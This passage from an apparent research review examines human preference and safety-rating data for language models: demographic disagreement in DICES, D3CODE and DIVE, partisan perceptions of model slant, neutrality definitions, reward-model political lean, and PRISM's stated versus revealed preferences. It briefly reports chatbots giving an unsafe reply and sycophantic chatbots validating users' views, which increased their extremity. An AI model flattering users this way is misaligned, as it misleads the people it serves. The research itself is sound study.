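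The results for all languages together were similar. English makes up less than a third of those data, so if raters in the other languages had, on the whole, strongly rewarded agreement, the effect would have appeared in the combined results. Opposite tendencies in two languages could still cancel out, though. In most pairs, both answers agreed with the user to the same degree, so raters had few chances to reward agreement.

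### Separating language from country

Americans read English in Meta's survey and Italians read Italian, so any difference between them could come from the country or the language. Participants in India chose between English and Hindi. Those who prefer English probably differ from those who prefer Hindi in education, region and income, so comparing the two groups wouldn't isolate the effect of language. A cleaner test would assign bilingual people to a language at random.

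Language matters because it changes what models write. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that models make systematically different moral judgements in different languages, and that translation alone doesn't account for this. In every language except Hindi, the Qwen model it examined reasoned mainly in utilitarian terms, judging actions by their overall consequences. Meta's researchers found a milder example when a small Llama model wrote introductions to a paper about Wikipedia. The English version stressed civic engagement and inclusivity, while the Hindi one stressed free access, neutrality and saving time.

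Style changes too. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compares advice on personal relationships in 12 languages, measuring how attentive it is to other people, how much emotion it expresses, how tentative it is and how positive it sounds. Prompting a model in a particular language has different effects from asking it to adopt a cultural persona, and the size of these effects varies considerably between models.

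Both studies measure how models behave, not what people prefer. If a model gives more tentative advice in one language, speakers of that language may like it that way, or the model may have learned a habit from its training data that irritates them. The finding still matters for studies of preferences, because groups that each rate answers generated in their own language are rating different answers. Meta's survey avoided this problem by translating a fixed set of answers. In Community Alignment, translators worked on the prompts and Llama generated the answers, so an Italian and a Brazilian may have seen different answers to the same question.

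Other researchers collect judgements from speakers of several languages to teach models about local culture. The Aya red-teaming dataset (2024) contains prompts in eight languages that people consider harmful either everywhere or only in a particular culture, but it doesn't record which answers people prefer. *CARE* (2025) uses multilingual human preferences to improve models' cultural awareness. Training on its data raised the average score of Swallow, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 3.41 to 3.81, though one of the five scores in that average fell. This gain suggests that the preferences contained cultural information the model lacked, but it doesn't show that speakers of one language want more formal or more direct answers than speakers of another.

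Agarwal and colleagues instead kept the language constant. They used a language model to turn survey answers from 20 countries into preference data, all in English, so that countries would differ in values and not in wording. They then trained separate models for individual countries and asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan to compare these models' answers with those of other models. Participants tended to choose the answers from their own country's model as more typical of their country's values.

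This suggests that people can recognise national values in an assistant's answers, at least when the differences are large. Agarwal and colleagues used the 36 prompts on which the models' answers differed most, and asked participants which answer was typical of the country, not which one they preferred. A young Brazilian might recognise an answer that defers to parents as typically Brazilian and still prefer the other one.

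## Safety ratings with many raters per conversation

In Community Alignment, ten or more people judged the same answers to some prompts, but those prompts avoided contested subjects. Safety researchers have asked dozens of people whose backgrounds they knew to judge the same conversation, often one in which a user had deliberately tried to provoke an unsafe answer. With that many raters, they can check whether members of a group share a view or only one member holds it.

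*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a user told a chatbot, "let's look for the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user came back. Of the 23 Black Americans who rated this answer, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white Americans.

A dataset with one rater from each group could easily have failed to show this difference. At those rates, a randomly chosen Black rater and white rater would agree 44% of the time on whether the answer was unsafe. Only the Black rater would call it unsafe 45% of the time, and only the white rater 11% of the time.

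Even with two dozen raters per group, a single conversation isn't enough to establish whether the groups differ. If their opinions were identical, a gap this large would still appear by chance in about 2% of conversations, or roughly seven of the 350 that these people judged. Homan and colleagues also picked this conversation because it illustrates their point. Stronger evidence has to come from patterns across many conversations.

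### How DICES was made

The example comes from DICES, a public dataset that Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues built to study disagreement about safety (*DICES Dataset*, 2023). They drew its conversations from about 8,000 in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an undesirable answer. The conversations date from Google's work on LaMDA, a 2022 chatbot model that newer ones have since replaced. Each conversation has at most five turns, and raters judged the chatbot's last answer.

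| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters | 173 (93 in India, 80 in the United States) | 123, all in the United States |
| Raters excluded for poor work | 13 | 19 |
| Ratings per conversation | 60–70 | 104 after exclusions |
| Safety criteria | 24 | 16 |

In DICES-350, every rater judged every conversation. Of the 104 raters whose work passed quality checks, 57 were women and 47 were men. By ethnicity, 25 were white, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. Nearly half belonged to Generation Z, the youngest of three age groups.

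The questions asked whether the answer contained harmful content, unfair bias or misinformation, whether it took a political side, and whether it broke rules on polarising topics and endorsements. Aroyo and colleagues counted an answer as unsafe if the rater said yes to any question. A rater who objected only to a product endorsement therefore counted the same as one who saw incitement to hatred.

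By this rule, 33% of the ratings in DICES-350 were "unsafe", just over 60% were "safe", and the rest were "unsure". Google's safety experts were stricter. They disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of the conversations, and in most of those (30% of all conversations) the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe".

### Agreement within and between groups

If a group has its own view of safety, its members should agree with one another more than they agree with outsiders. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) measures this with the group association index, which divides agreement within the group by agreement between members and outsiders. Both are corrected for chance in much the same way as Cohen's kappa.

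Suppose half of all ratings are "unsafe", so two ratings picked at random match 50% of the time. If two members of a group agree on 70% of conversations, their agreement corrected for chance is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. If a member and an outsider agree on 60%, the corrected figure is 0.20. The index is the ratio of the two, 0.40 / 0.20 = 2. An index of 1 means membership makes no difference to agreement, and an index below 1 means members agree more with outsiders than with each other. The index does not measure how strict a group is.

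To test whether their results could be due to chance, Prabhakaran and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters and recalculated the index. This keeps each person's ratings together, so the test doesn't treat hundreds of ratings from one unusual rater as independent observations.

In DICES-350, neither age nor gender alone produced an index significantly different from 1. Among ethnic groups, only Latino raters did, at 1.14. Some combinations of ethnicity and gender stood out more:

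| Group | Raters | Agreement within group | Agreement with outsiders | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latina women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Agreement was low everywhere, so most disagreement was between individuals, including those of the same background. Of the five indices in the table, only the one for white men remained significant after a correction for the number of tests, and it is based on nine people. Even with a hundred ratings per conversation, there may be very few people in each combination of characteristics.

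Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute the white men's cohesion to their choosing "safe" almost three times as often as "unsafe". This is probably not the whole explanation, because the index already corrects for how often people choose each verdict. The white men must also have tended to object to the same conversations.

### Gender and ethnicity together

The index shows whether a group is cohesive, but not whether it calls more answers unsafe. Homan and colleagues addressed that question with a multilevel model, which estimates several influences on each rating at once:

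tendency to say "unsafe" = baseline + this rater's strictness + this conversation's harmfulness + effects of gender, ethnicity, age and education + effects of combinations

Combinations of gender and ethnicity matter because opposite effects can cancel out. Suppose that white men call 30% of answers unsafe, white women 40%, Asian men 40% and Asian women 20%. White women are then 10 points stricter than white men, and Asian women are 20 points more lenient than Asian men. But if the four groups are equal in size, women average 30% and men 35%, while white raters average 35% and Asian raters 30%, so neither gender nor ethnicity seems to matter much when considered alone.

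Homan and colleagues found this kind of pattern in 101,286 ratings by 252 raters from both parts of DICES. Ethnicity and gender had no clear effects on their own, but South Asian women were more likely than white raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. The odds for East Asian women were 53.5% lower than for white men, which would reduce a 12% chance of an "unsafe" rating to about 6%. This difference between South and East Asian women may also explain why Asian women agreed so little with one another in the GRASP analysis, which has a single Asian category.

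Adding these combinations improved the model only slightly, raising the share of variation attributed to recorded characteristics and the phase of data collection from 28.1% to 29.7%.

The severity of a conversation affected some groups' ratings more than others'. Indigenous raters had an estimated 20% chance of calling a conversation unsafe if experts considered it benign, and a 53% chance if experts considered it extreme. For white raters, the difference was only 11 percentage points. However, there were just ten Indigenous raters, from peoples as different as Native Hawaiians and Mexican Indigenous groups.

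The effect of age is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. One passage associates each step up in age group with 35% fewer "safe" ratings, but the discussion describes younger raters as stricter.

DICES is also limited as evidence about differences between countries, because neither paper directly compares its Indian and American raters. Homan and colleagues estimate that the chance of an "unsafe" rating from South Asian raters rose from 11% in the first phase of data collection to 63% in the last, while the chance from white raters rose from 7% to 13%. They suspect that raters of colour react more strongly to harmful content, which was more common in the last phase. But the last phase used only raters in the United States, while the first also used raters in India, so some of the increase could reflect a difference between South Asians in the two countries.

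### Offensive comments in 21 countries

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) is a larger comparison of countries, but it uses social media comments rather than answers from an assistant. Its 4,309 participants came from 21 countries, grouped into eight cultural regions. They rated 4,554 comments in English on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". At least three people from each region rated each comment.

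Participants also completed a questionnaire about six moral values: care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), authority, loyalty and purity. Davani and colleagues used the answers to group people with similar values into six clusters, regardless of region.

Of three kinds of comment, Davani and colleagues found that raters disagreed most about those that mentioned a religion, gender or sexual orientation. The standard deviation of the labels averaged 0.47 for these comments, 0.41 for comments drawn at random from those with middling toxicity scores, and 0.31 for comments that expressed moral sentiments. Most raters in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab countries labeled one comment about transgender athletes offensive, while most raters in the other four regions did not.

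These figures show that people disagree about comments on social groups, but not that the disagreement is between regions. The paper describes the measure inconsistently, once as the spread of individual labels and once as the spread of the regions' majority verdicts. The first includes disagreement within regions, and the second can easily reflect chance because each majority comes from only three people. If everyone in the world had a 50% chance of finding a comment offensive, the eight regional verdicts would be coin tosses, and their standard deviation would average between 0.46 and 0.50, depending on the formula.

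The group association index is better evidence about regions. It was 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa, 1.31 for North America and 1.22 for Western Europe, but only 1.04 for the Indian region and 1.00 for China and its neighbours. As in DICES, agreement was low even within the more cohesive regions. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.14 among raters from sub-Saharan Africa, compared with 0.10 between them and raters from elsewhere.

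Raters who shared moral values did not consistently agree more than raters who shared a region. One moral-values cluster had the highest index of all, at 1.46, and another had the lowest, at 0.75.

Language may have hidden some regional differences. People in North America, Oceania and Western Europe said they did not understand a comment about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and in China and its neighbours. English slang is unlikely to be clearer to people in China than to people in Australia, so some participants may have guessed when they didn't understand a comment, which would lower agreement within their region.

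### Biased, violent and explicit images

The DIVE dataset has larger and more even groups than DICES, but its raters judged AI-generated images. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited people in the United States and the United Kingdom, with 23 to 25 people for each of the 30 combinations of two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups. After quality checks, 637 raters remained. Each judged about 50 of 1,000 images together with the prompts that had produced them, and people from at least 20 of the 30 combinations rated each image.

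Raters scored how harmful they found the image themselves and how harmful other people would find it. These are the average scores, from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful):

| Group | Harmful to me | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Latino | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
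| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |

The ethnic labels are loose, since "East Asian" includes people from the Middle East and "South Asian" includes people from Southeast Asia. Age made almost no difference, and all three age groups averaged 0.96 or 0.97 for harm to oneself.

The gaps between groups are statistically clear but modest. Rastogi and colleagues estimate a 57% probability that a Black rater gives a higher score than a white rater, and a 55% probability that a woman gives a higher score than a man. A probability of 50% would mean no difference.

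To find out what divided the groups, Rastogi and colleagues simulated ordinary safety reviews, which often use only a few raters. For each image, they drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, and averaged each set to decide whether the image was unsafe. They repeated this 100 times and counted the images on which the two verdicts differed at least half the time.

Ethnic groups differed most over images with biased or stereotyped content, such as the results of the prompt "a group of typical scientists". The Black, Latino and South Asian groups each flagged 24 to 28 of these images that everyone else considered safe, or about 5% to 6% of the 450 in the set. White raters considered 17 images safe that everyone else flagged. Women flagged 9 to 14 images in each category (bias, violence and sexual content) that men considered safe.

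Reviewers trained in safety policy also missed many of the biased images that DIVE's raters found harmful. This reverses the pattern in DICES, where the experts were stricter than the crowd, partly because Rastogi and colleagues looked for images on which the trained reviewers had disagreed with one another or with the person who submitted the image. In 366 of the 1,000 cases, the submitter had called the image unsafe and all five reviewers had called it safe.

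### Requests to a chatbot

The newest of these datasets is again about chatbots, but its raters judged users' requests rather than the answers. For *PluriHarms* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues had 100 Americans score the same 150 requests from 0 to 100. A language model had written versions of each request at 11 levels of harm, and the researchers mostly chose versions from the middle of the range, where they expected people to disagree.

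Features of the requests explained 27.3% of the variation in scores, far more than raters' demographic and psychological traits, which explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. A low figure for traits is expected because they can explain only why one person gives higher scores than another on average.

Requests involving harm to children, self-harm or crime received higher scores, and those involving psychological or social harm received lower ones. People who had experienced more abuse online gave higher scores, while men and more educated people gave lower ones. Ethnicity and the importance of religion had no significant effect on their own, although ethnicity slightly changed how much weight people gave to harm to children.

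Individuals differed in consistent ways. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a person's scores for 100 requests, it predicted that person's other scores with an average error of about 20 points. With the average of everyone's scores instead, the error was about 25 points.

### Different standards or different use of the scale

A group that gives higher scores may see more harm, or it may use higher numbers for the same degree of harm. DIVE's separate questions about harm to oneself and harm to others help distinguish these explanations. A habit of choosing high numbers should affect both questions equally, but the gap between Black and white raters falls from 0.43 points for harm to oneself to 0.20 for harm to others, and the gap between women and men falls from 0.23 to 0.09. Part of each gap therefore seems to reflect how harmful raters found the images to themselves.

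Latino raters stood out mainly on biased images, which a general rating habit would not explain. Women and South Asian raters flagged more images in all three categories, so a generally lower threshold for harm could explain more of their results.

In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) examined whether each step up the scale means the same thing in different groups. For every score a group uses, they calculated how often an independent reference judges the same images unsafe. If the figures for scores of 1, 2 and 3 are 20%, 40% and 60%, each step indicates greater severity by the reference's standard. If all three are 40%, the group may still separate mild from extreme cases, but a developer can't use its choice between 1 and 3 to predict the reference's judgment.

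In DIVE, which groups seemed to diverge most depended on the standard of comparison. When Mishra and colleagues compared ratings with the verdicts of trained reviewers, higher scores from Latino and East Asian raters were the least reliable signs of greater severity. When they compared each group's ratings with those of everyone outside it, Black raters were the least aligned. This could mean that Black raters recognise harms that most other people overlook. If so, a developer who treated disagreement with the majority as carelessness would discard the judgements that the dataset was meant to capture.

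These differences in severity matter when a developer trains on the scores directly, as in experiments with toxicity ratings, or sets a threshold above which an assistant refuses. They can disappear when raters choose between two answers, because a strict rater and a lenient one may still agree on which is safer.

An "unsafe" rating also doesn't show what the rater would have preferred, because raters in DICES judged one answer at a time and saw no alternatives. One person who objected to the reply about the lynching tree might have wanted the chatbot to refuse to continue, while another might have wanted it to explain the history of lynching.

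## Political leaning and the answers people prefer

In HUMAINE, party affected the ranking of models less than age did, but most conversations were about everyday matters. In other studies, researchers have asked liberals and conservatives to judge answers to political questions, to see whether their preferences differ. Almost all of this work is American. The main experiments used only political prompts, so HUMAINE remains the best evidence on everyday ones.

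### Which answers look slanted

In 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. The topics included gun control, school vouchers, tariffs and the death penalty. They then showed 10,007 Americans pairs of answers without naming the models and collected 180,126 judgements, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). In Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, Grimmer explained that participants said whether one answer, both or neither was biased, and in which direction.

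OpenAI's o3 had an average slant of −0.17, where a negative number means a slant towards the Democrats. Participants saw it as left-leaning on 27 topics and neutral on three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −0.02. Participants saw no slant on 21 topics, a slant towards the Democrats on six and a slant towards the Republicans on three. Newer models have since replaced both.

Democrats and Republicans largely agreed on the direction of the slant but not on its size. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that on 18 of the 30 questions, both parties saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, but Republicans thought it was stronger. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes the results when the researchers repeated the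 study with models released by late summer 2025. Republicans again saw the most slant, while Democrats saw it in three of five major models.

This agreement is evidence that people don't simply call an answer biased when they disagree with it. If they did, Democrats would have seen left-leaning answers as neutral. But a Democrat could recognise that an answer was slanted and still like it. For example, one answer, from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence.

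Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also instructed models to be neutral. The new answers used words such as "complex" and "balance" more often, and participants, especially Republicans, saw less bias in them. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models.

In the repeat study, Democrats, Republicans and Independents all rated answers that people had judged unslanted higher in quality than answers slanted towards either party. Hall concludes that Americans on the whole want neutral answers to contentious questions rather than answers that echo their opinions.

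The causation could also be reversed, with people calling an answer unslanted because they like it. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this from three experiments with 3,285 people and four political topics. Participants preferred chatbots that validated their opinions to chatbots that challenged them. They also regarded the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. If people judge bias this way, their high ratings for "unslanted" answers partly reflect how much those answers agree with them.

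### What people give up for balance

To separate people's preference for answers they agree with from their preference for balanced answers, researchers have to set the slant of each answer themselves. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for 20 divisive issues in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They took 200 questions from Reddit, some neutral ("Should Abortion be legal?") and some loaded ("Why isn't affirmative action racist?"). Five models answered each question in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer arguing for each side and a balanced answer with one short paragraph per side. The answers were about 150 words, and the researchers removed bold type and headings so formatting would not affect the ratings.

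The 7,434 American participants each gave their position on four issues and read one answer about each issue. They then rated their agreement with seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response", on a five-point scale. The researchers converted the ratings to scores from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree), so one step on the scale is worth 0.25. The table shows average approval.

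| Answer | Conservative side of the issue | Liberal side of the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, usual answer | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick, usual answer | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

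Agreement had the largest effect. Both sides scored an answer that argued their own position 0.27 higher than one that argued the opposite, slightly more than one step on the scale. The two sides differed much less on the models' usual answers, with gaps from 0.01 for Grok to 0.12 for GPT-5.4.

Both sides' approval of the balanced answer was only about 0.06 lower than their approval of an answer that took their side. This helps reconcile the two earlier findings, because the strong preference for agreement that Rathje and colleagues found came from comparing chatbots that agreed with users against ones that disagreed.

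It also suggests why Hall found that people rated unslanted answers above those slanted towards their own party. When Stray and colleagues asked whether an answer was fair, people scored balanced answers at most 2% below answers that took their side. Many people apparently see an argument for their own position as fair, so in Hall's data they may have counted such answers as unslanted.

Balanced answers were much less popular on some issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the one that took their side. On cutting police funding, liberals' approval was 14% lower. Because the balanced answers gave both sides equal space, Stray and colleagues attribute the lower approval to people objecting to the other side being included at all. One participant wrote "There are not two sides of this coin" about school vouchers.

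Stray and colleagues grouped people by their position on each issue rather than by party. Opinions on some issues, such as labour unions and the death penalty, only loosely follow the liberal-conservative divide. Comparing Democrats with Republicans puts some people who disagree about an issue in the same group, which makes agreement seem less important than it is.

The participants rated one answer at a time rather than choosing between answers. Based on the averages in the table, one side would have to make up about 78% of raters before the answer that argued its position scored higher overall than the balanced one. When preference data for training comes from pairwise choices, however, a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. If most people on each side slightly preferred the answer that agreed with them, a much smaller majority could be enough for that side's answer to beat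 the balanced one.

People may also choose a chatbot for its politics before they read any of its answers. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026), participants chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot to check facts. Most liberals (88.8%) and moderates (75.4%) chose the left-leaning one, while most conservatives (64.2%) chose the right-leaning one. Political agreement cannot fully explain these choices, since moderates had no obvious reason to favour the left. They may have expected the left-leaning chatbot to be more accurate, or people who called themselves moderates may have leaned left.

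### Refusals, disclaimers and tone

Partisans seem to value neutrality about equally, since the two sides' approval of balanced answers was almost identical. Many PRISM participants had also asked for an AI that does not push opinions. Partisans might differ in how they react to refusals and disclaimers and in what tone they like, but there is much less evidence on these questions.

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) gives a hint about how people react to refusals. Participants discussed government spending with a chatbot that was neutral, argued for more defence spending or argued for less. Eight of the 60 conservative men became confrontational, compared with one of the 176 liberals. The researchers think this was partly because the neutral chatbot would not align with the men's views. But some of the eight were talking to the chatbot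 that argued for less defence spending, so disagreement alone could explain their anger. Eight people are also too few to support a claim about conservatives.

An assistant can decline to take sides but still answer, by giving a good argument for each side without a verdict, or it can refuse to discuss politics. Researchers could test how well Democrats and Republicans tolerate each approach by showing them the same answer with and without a disclaimer, as well as a refusal. None of these experiments made that comparison.

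Rathje and colleagues provide the best evidence on tone. They found that validation made people enjoy a conversation, while a one-sided selection of facts made their attitudes more extreme. A chatbot's manner can therefore please people separately from the information it gives. But validating someone's opinion also means agreeing with it, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of tone.

Tone may also affect whether people notice disagreement. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), chatbots presented themselves as Democrats or Republicans and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. 27% of participants did not perceive the stance the researchers intended. Politeness could be one reason, since people may not recognise a courteous objection as disagreement. Another could be that participants expected chatbots from their own party to agree with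 them and chatbots from the other party to disagree.

Stray and colleagues found lower approval of answers to emotionally or politically loaded questions, especially of the models' usual answers. The models may have handled anger badly, or participants, who were reading other people's questions, may have thought less of an answer because the hostile question irritated them. Some participants wrote that applying cost-benefit analysis to moral problems was dehumanising. This complaint is about the reasoning in an answer, and people on either political side could make it.

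### Cross-party approval as a goal

In July 2025, the Trump administration issued an executive order asking that the AI models federal agencies buy be "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". According to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable*, the order defines bias broadly enough to include concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. People who disagree about whether those concepts are biased will also disagree about whether a model is neutral.

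Stray and colleagues propose a definition that avoids having officials or companies decide what is neutral. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two sides' average approval of an answer. First, discard any answer if another one pleases one side more and the other side at least as much. From those that remain, choose the answer with the smallest gap:

neutral answer = the remaining answer with the smallest |s₁ − s₂|

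The first step keeps the method from rewarding answers that both sides find equally poor. In the table's averages, Grok's answer and the balanced answer each have a gap of 0.01, but both sides prefer the balanced answer, so the first step eliminates Grok's. When Stray and colleagues applied the definition to each issue separately, the balanced answer won on 60% of the issues, and no other type of answer won on more than 15%.

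Stray and colleagues argue for this goal on the grounds of trust. They compare an assistant to a mediator, who is useful only while accepted by both sides, and they would rather have one source that everyone trusts than a separate source for each camp. They found that people who approved of an answer were more willing to trust the AI and use it again. They also expect cross-party judgement to improve the arguments, because a side should object when an answer makes its case weakly, and the other side should object when that case is misleading.

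Critics reply that an answer can please both sides and still be wrong. Hall, who favours measuring slant as users perceive it, gives the example of someone who asked Google's Gemini in February 2024 whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more. Gemini answered that this was for each person to decide. Hall thinks a model should set out competing perspectives when a question depends on values or the evidence is mixed, but state the conclusion plainly when the evidence is overwhelming.

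Stray and colleagues limited their study to questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon emissions, partly for this reason. They predict that approval from both sides will also encourage accuracy, because people will object to misleading claims. That can only work for errors that people notice, and both sides may approve of a false statistic if neither knows it is false. The study didn't measure whether the balanced answers were more or less accurate than the others, so it doesn't resolve this objection.

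It is also hard to decide which sides an answer should represent. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 1,208 Americans to write their opinions and rate how well eight models' answers represented them. Participants also voted on one another's statements, and the researchers used these votes to group people with similar opinions. They found six groups on gun control. They counted an opinion as represented if the group holding it rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average. By this measure, the models represented about 39% of opinions on average.

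Poole-Dayan and colleagues then compared the range of opinions that seven of these models represented with the models' slant scores from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. The models that people saw as less slanted tended to represent fewer opinions (correlation −0.41). With only seven models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong more than a third of the time. If the pattern is real, bland answers could explain it, because they favour no side and represent hardly anyone's opinions.

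Perceived slant can also differ from the bias that other methods measure. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) had models answer multiple-choice survey questions while pretending to be American voters. All the models were on the Democratic side, but xAI's Grok models were the most conservative on average. In the first Westwood study, Americans who read ordinary answers to political questions saw xAI's models as the second most left-leaning, and those in the repeat saw Grok as the most left-leaning. A model's survey choices may be a poor guide to the arguments it writes for users, and the studies may have tested different versions of Grok.

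Even measures based on the arguments in an answer depend on the instructions given to the model. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a reply to a *Washington Post* audit, tested ChatGPT under looser versions of the audit's rules. Without the 30-word limit, 62% of answers contained only left-leaning arguments. Without any of the audit's standing instructions, the share fell to 34%. Thirty words leave little room for a second point of view, so a strict limit can make a model seem more partisan than it is in ordinary use.

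This is a reason to ask people about the answers they would actually see, but their perceptions can also be wrong. Stray and colleagues cite the "hostile media effect", the tendency of people with strong opinions to see even-handed coverage as biased against them. An answer would have to lean towards such a person's side to seem neutral to them. Averaging over both sides can cancel these errors only if the errors are about equally strong on each side.

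### Truthfulness and left-leaning reward models

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that training a model to be honest and harmless must move it to the left, because harm avoidance, fairness, inclusivity and respect for evidence agree with progressive principles and often conflict with right-wing ones. On this view, a good assistant can't be politically neutral, and removing the lean would make it worse. The argument depends on a particular reading of those terms. A conservative could reply that protecting an unborn child is harm avoidance and that equal treatment regardless of race is fairness.

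In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, as similar as possible in style and length. Three publicly available reward models trained on ordinary preference data all scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

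Fulay and colleagues then trained their own reward models to score true statements above false ones. They trained language models of three sizes from the Pythia family on four sets of facts, including science questions and claims about entities from Wikipedia. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model favoured left-leaning statements, and the lean was usually stronger in larger models.

The researchers found very little political material in the training facts and removed it before training, so it does not explain the lean. They also trained a simple model that used only short sequences of words, to check whether false statements and right-leaning ones happened to share a style. Style could explain the lean for the facts that language models had written, but not for the other three sets.

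These results fit Hagendorff's argument but don't establish it. Most of the political statements were about what people should do, and "the government should raise the minimum wage" is not true or false in the way a claim about chemistry is. The models trained on facts also favoured left-leaning statements most strongly on labour unions but preferred right-leaning ones on taxation and the death penalty. It is hard to see why accurate statements would be left-leaning on unions and right-leaning on the death penalty.

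The lean may instead have come from the language models that Fulay and colleagues started with. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading open reward models and found that their values depended on the language model each was built on. All 12 of Fulay and colleagues' combinations used Pythia, so the 11 results in the same direction are not independent confirmations. One test would be to train the same models to reward falsehoods. The lean should reverse if truthfulness causes it and remain if it was inherited from Pythia.

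For the same reason, a left-leaning reward model isn't proof that its raters were left-wing. Fulay and colleagues' models came to lean left without any human judgements of political answers. Measuring how much raters' politics matter requires training otherwise identical models separately on ratings from liberals and conservatives.

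## Whether people reward what they say they want

The wishes and ratings described so far mostly come from separate analyses and often different people. PRISM recorded both for each participant, so researchers can check whether someone who asked for a quality later rewarded it.

Participants judged the same seven qualities in the opening survey and again after each conversation. After a conversation, they rated how well their favourite opening answer had done on each quality and how much that quality had influenced their choice. They could also mark a quality as not applicable.

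Kirk and colleagues averaged each person's later ratings across conversations and found that these averages correlated only weakly with the person's survey answers. The two later ratings correlated strongly with each other, except on safety. For example, people who thought an answer was well written usually gave that as a reason for choosing it.

Kirk and colleagues suggest several explanations. People may struggle to say what they want in the abstract, or may say what they think researchers want to hear. The models may not have offered the quality people said they wanted, or the conversation may not have called for it, as when someone who cares about safety asks only for recipes.

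Chen and colleagues give the average scores:

| Quality | Importance in survey | Reason for choosing | How well the chosen answer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | 90 | 83 | 82 |
| Factual and informative | 89 | 79 | 79 |
| Well written | 87 | 83 | 84 |
| Safe | 81 | 72 | 85 |
| Covers several viewpoints | 76 | 66 | 69 |
| Creative | 70 | 62 | 64 |
| Reflects my values | 54 | 67 | 74 |

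Only "reflects my values" scored higher as a reason in the conversations than in the survey. Part of this rise may come from missing answers, because the average excludes conversations where participants marked values as not applicable. They did so in 21% of unguided conversations and about 12% of all conversations. If each of these counted as 1, the lowest possible score, the average would be about 59 instead of 67. Missing answers could account for more than half of the rise, but not all of it. Participants marked "covers several viewpoints" as not applicable almost as often, and its average still fell.

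The conversation topics may explain some of the rest. PRISM's instructions steered two thirds of conversations towards values or controversies, where a person's values matter more than in most requests to an assistant. People may also read their own values into an answer they already like.

The chosen answers scored higher on safety than on anything else, but safety was a weaker reason for choosing them than helpfulness, factuality or good writing. If all four answers are safe, people can't use safety to choose between them, however much they care about it.

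### What the ratings rewarded

The reasons people give may differ from what influenced them, so Chen and colleagues also examined the ratings directly. They analysed 29,347 opening answers rated by 1,396 people, comparing only answers that the same person had rated for the same prompt. They measured 12 features of each answer. Seven were meant to correspond to the qualities in the survey. The survey had not covered the other five, which included length and refusal language.

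The table shows, for some of these features, how many points on the 100-point scale were associated with a one-standard-deviation increase, other things being equal.

| Feature | How Chen and colleagues measured it | Rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of words, on a logarithmic scale | +5.56 |
| Relevance | Similarity in meaning between answer and prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | Lines with list marks, headings or bold type | +1.93 |
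| Coherence | Absence of cut-off endings, invented dialogue and repetition | +1.58 |
| Caution | Phrases such as "seek professional help" | +0.05 |
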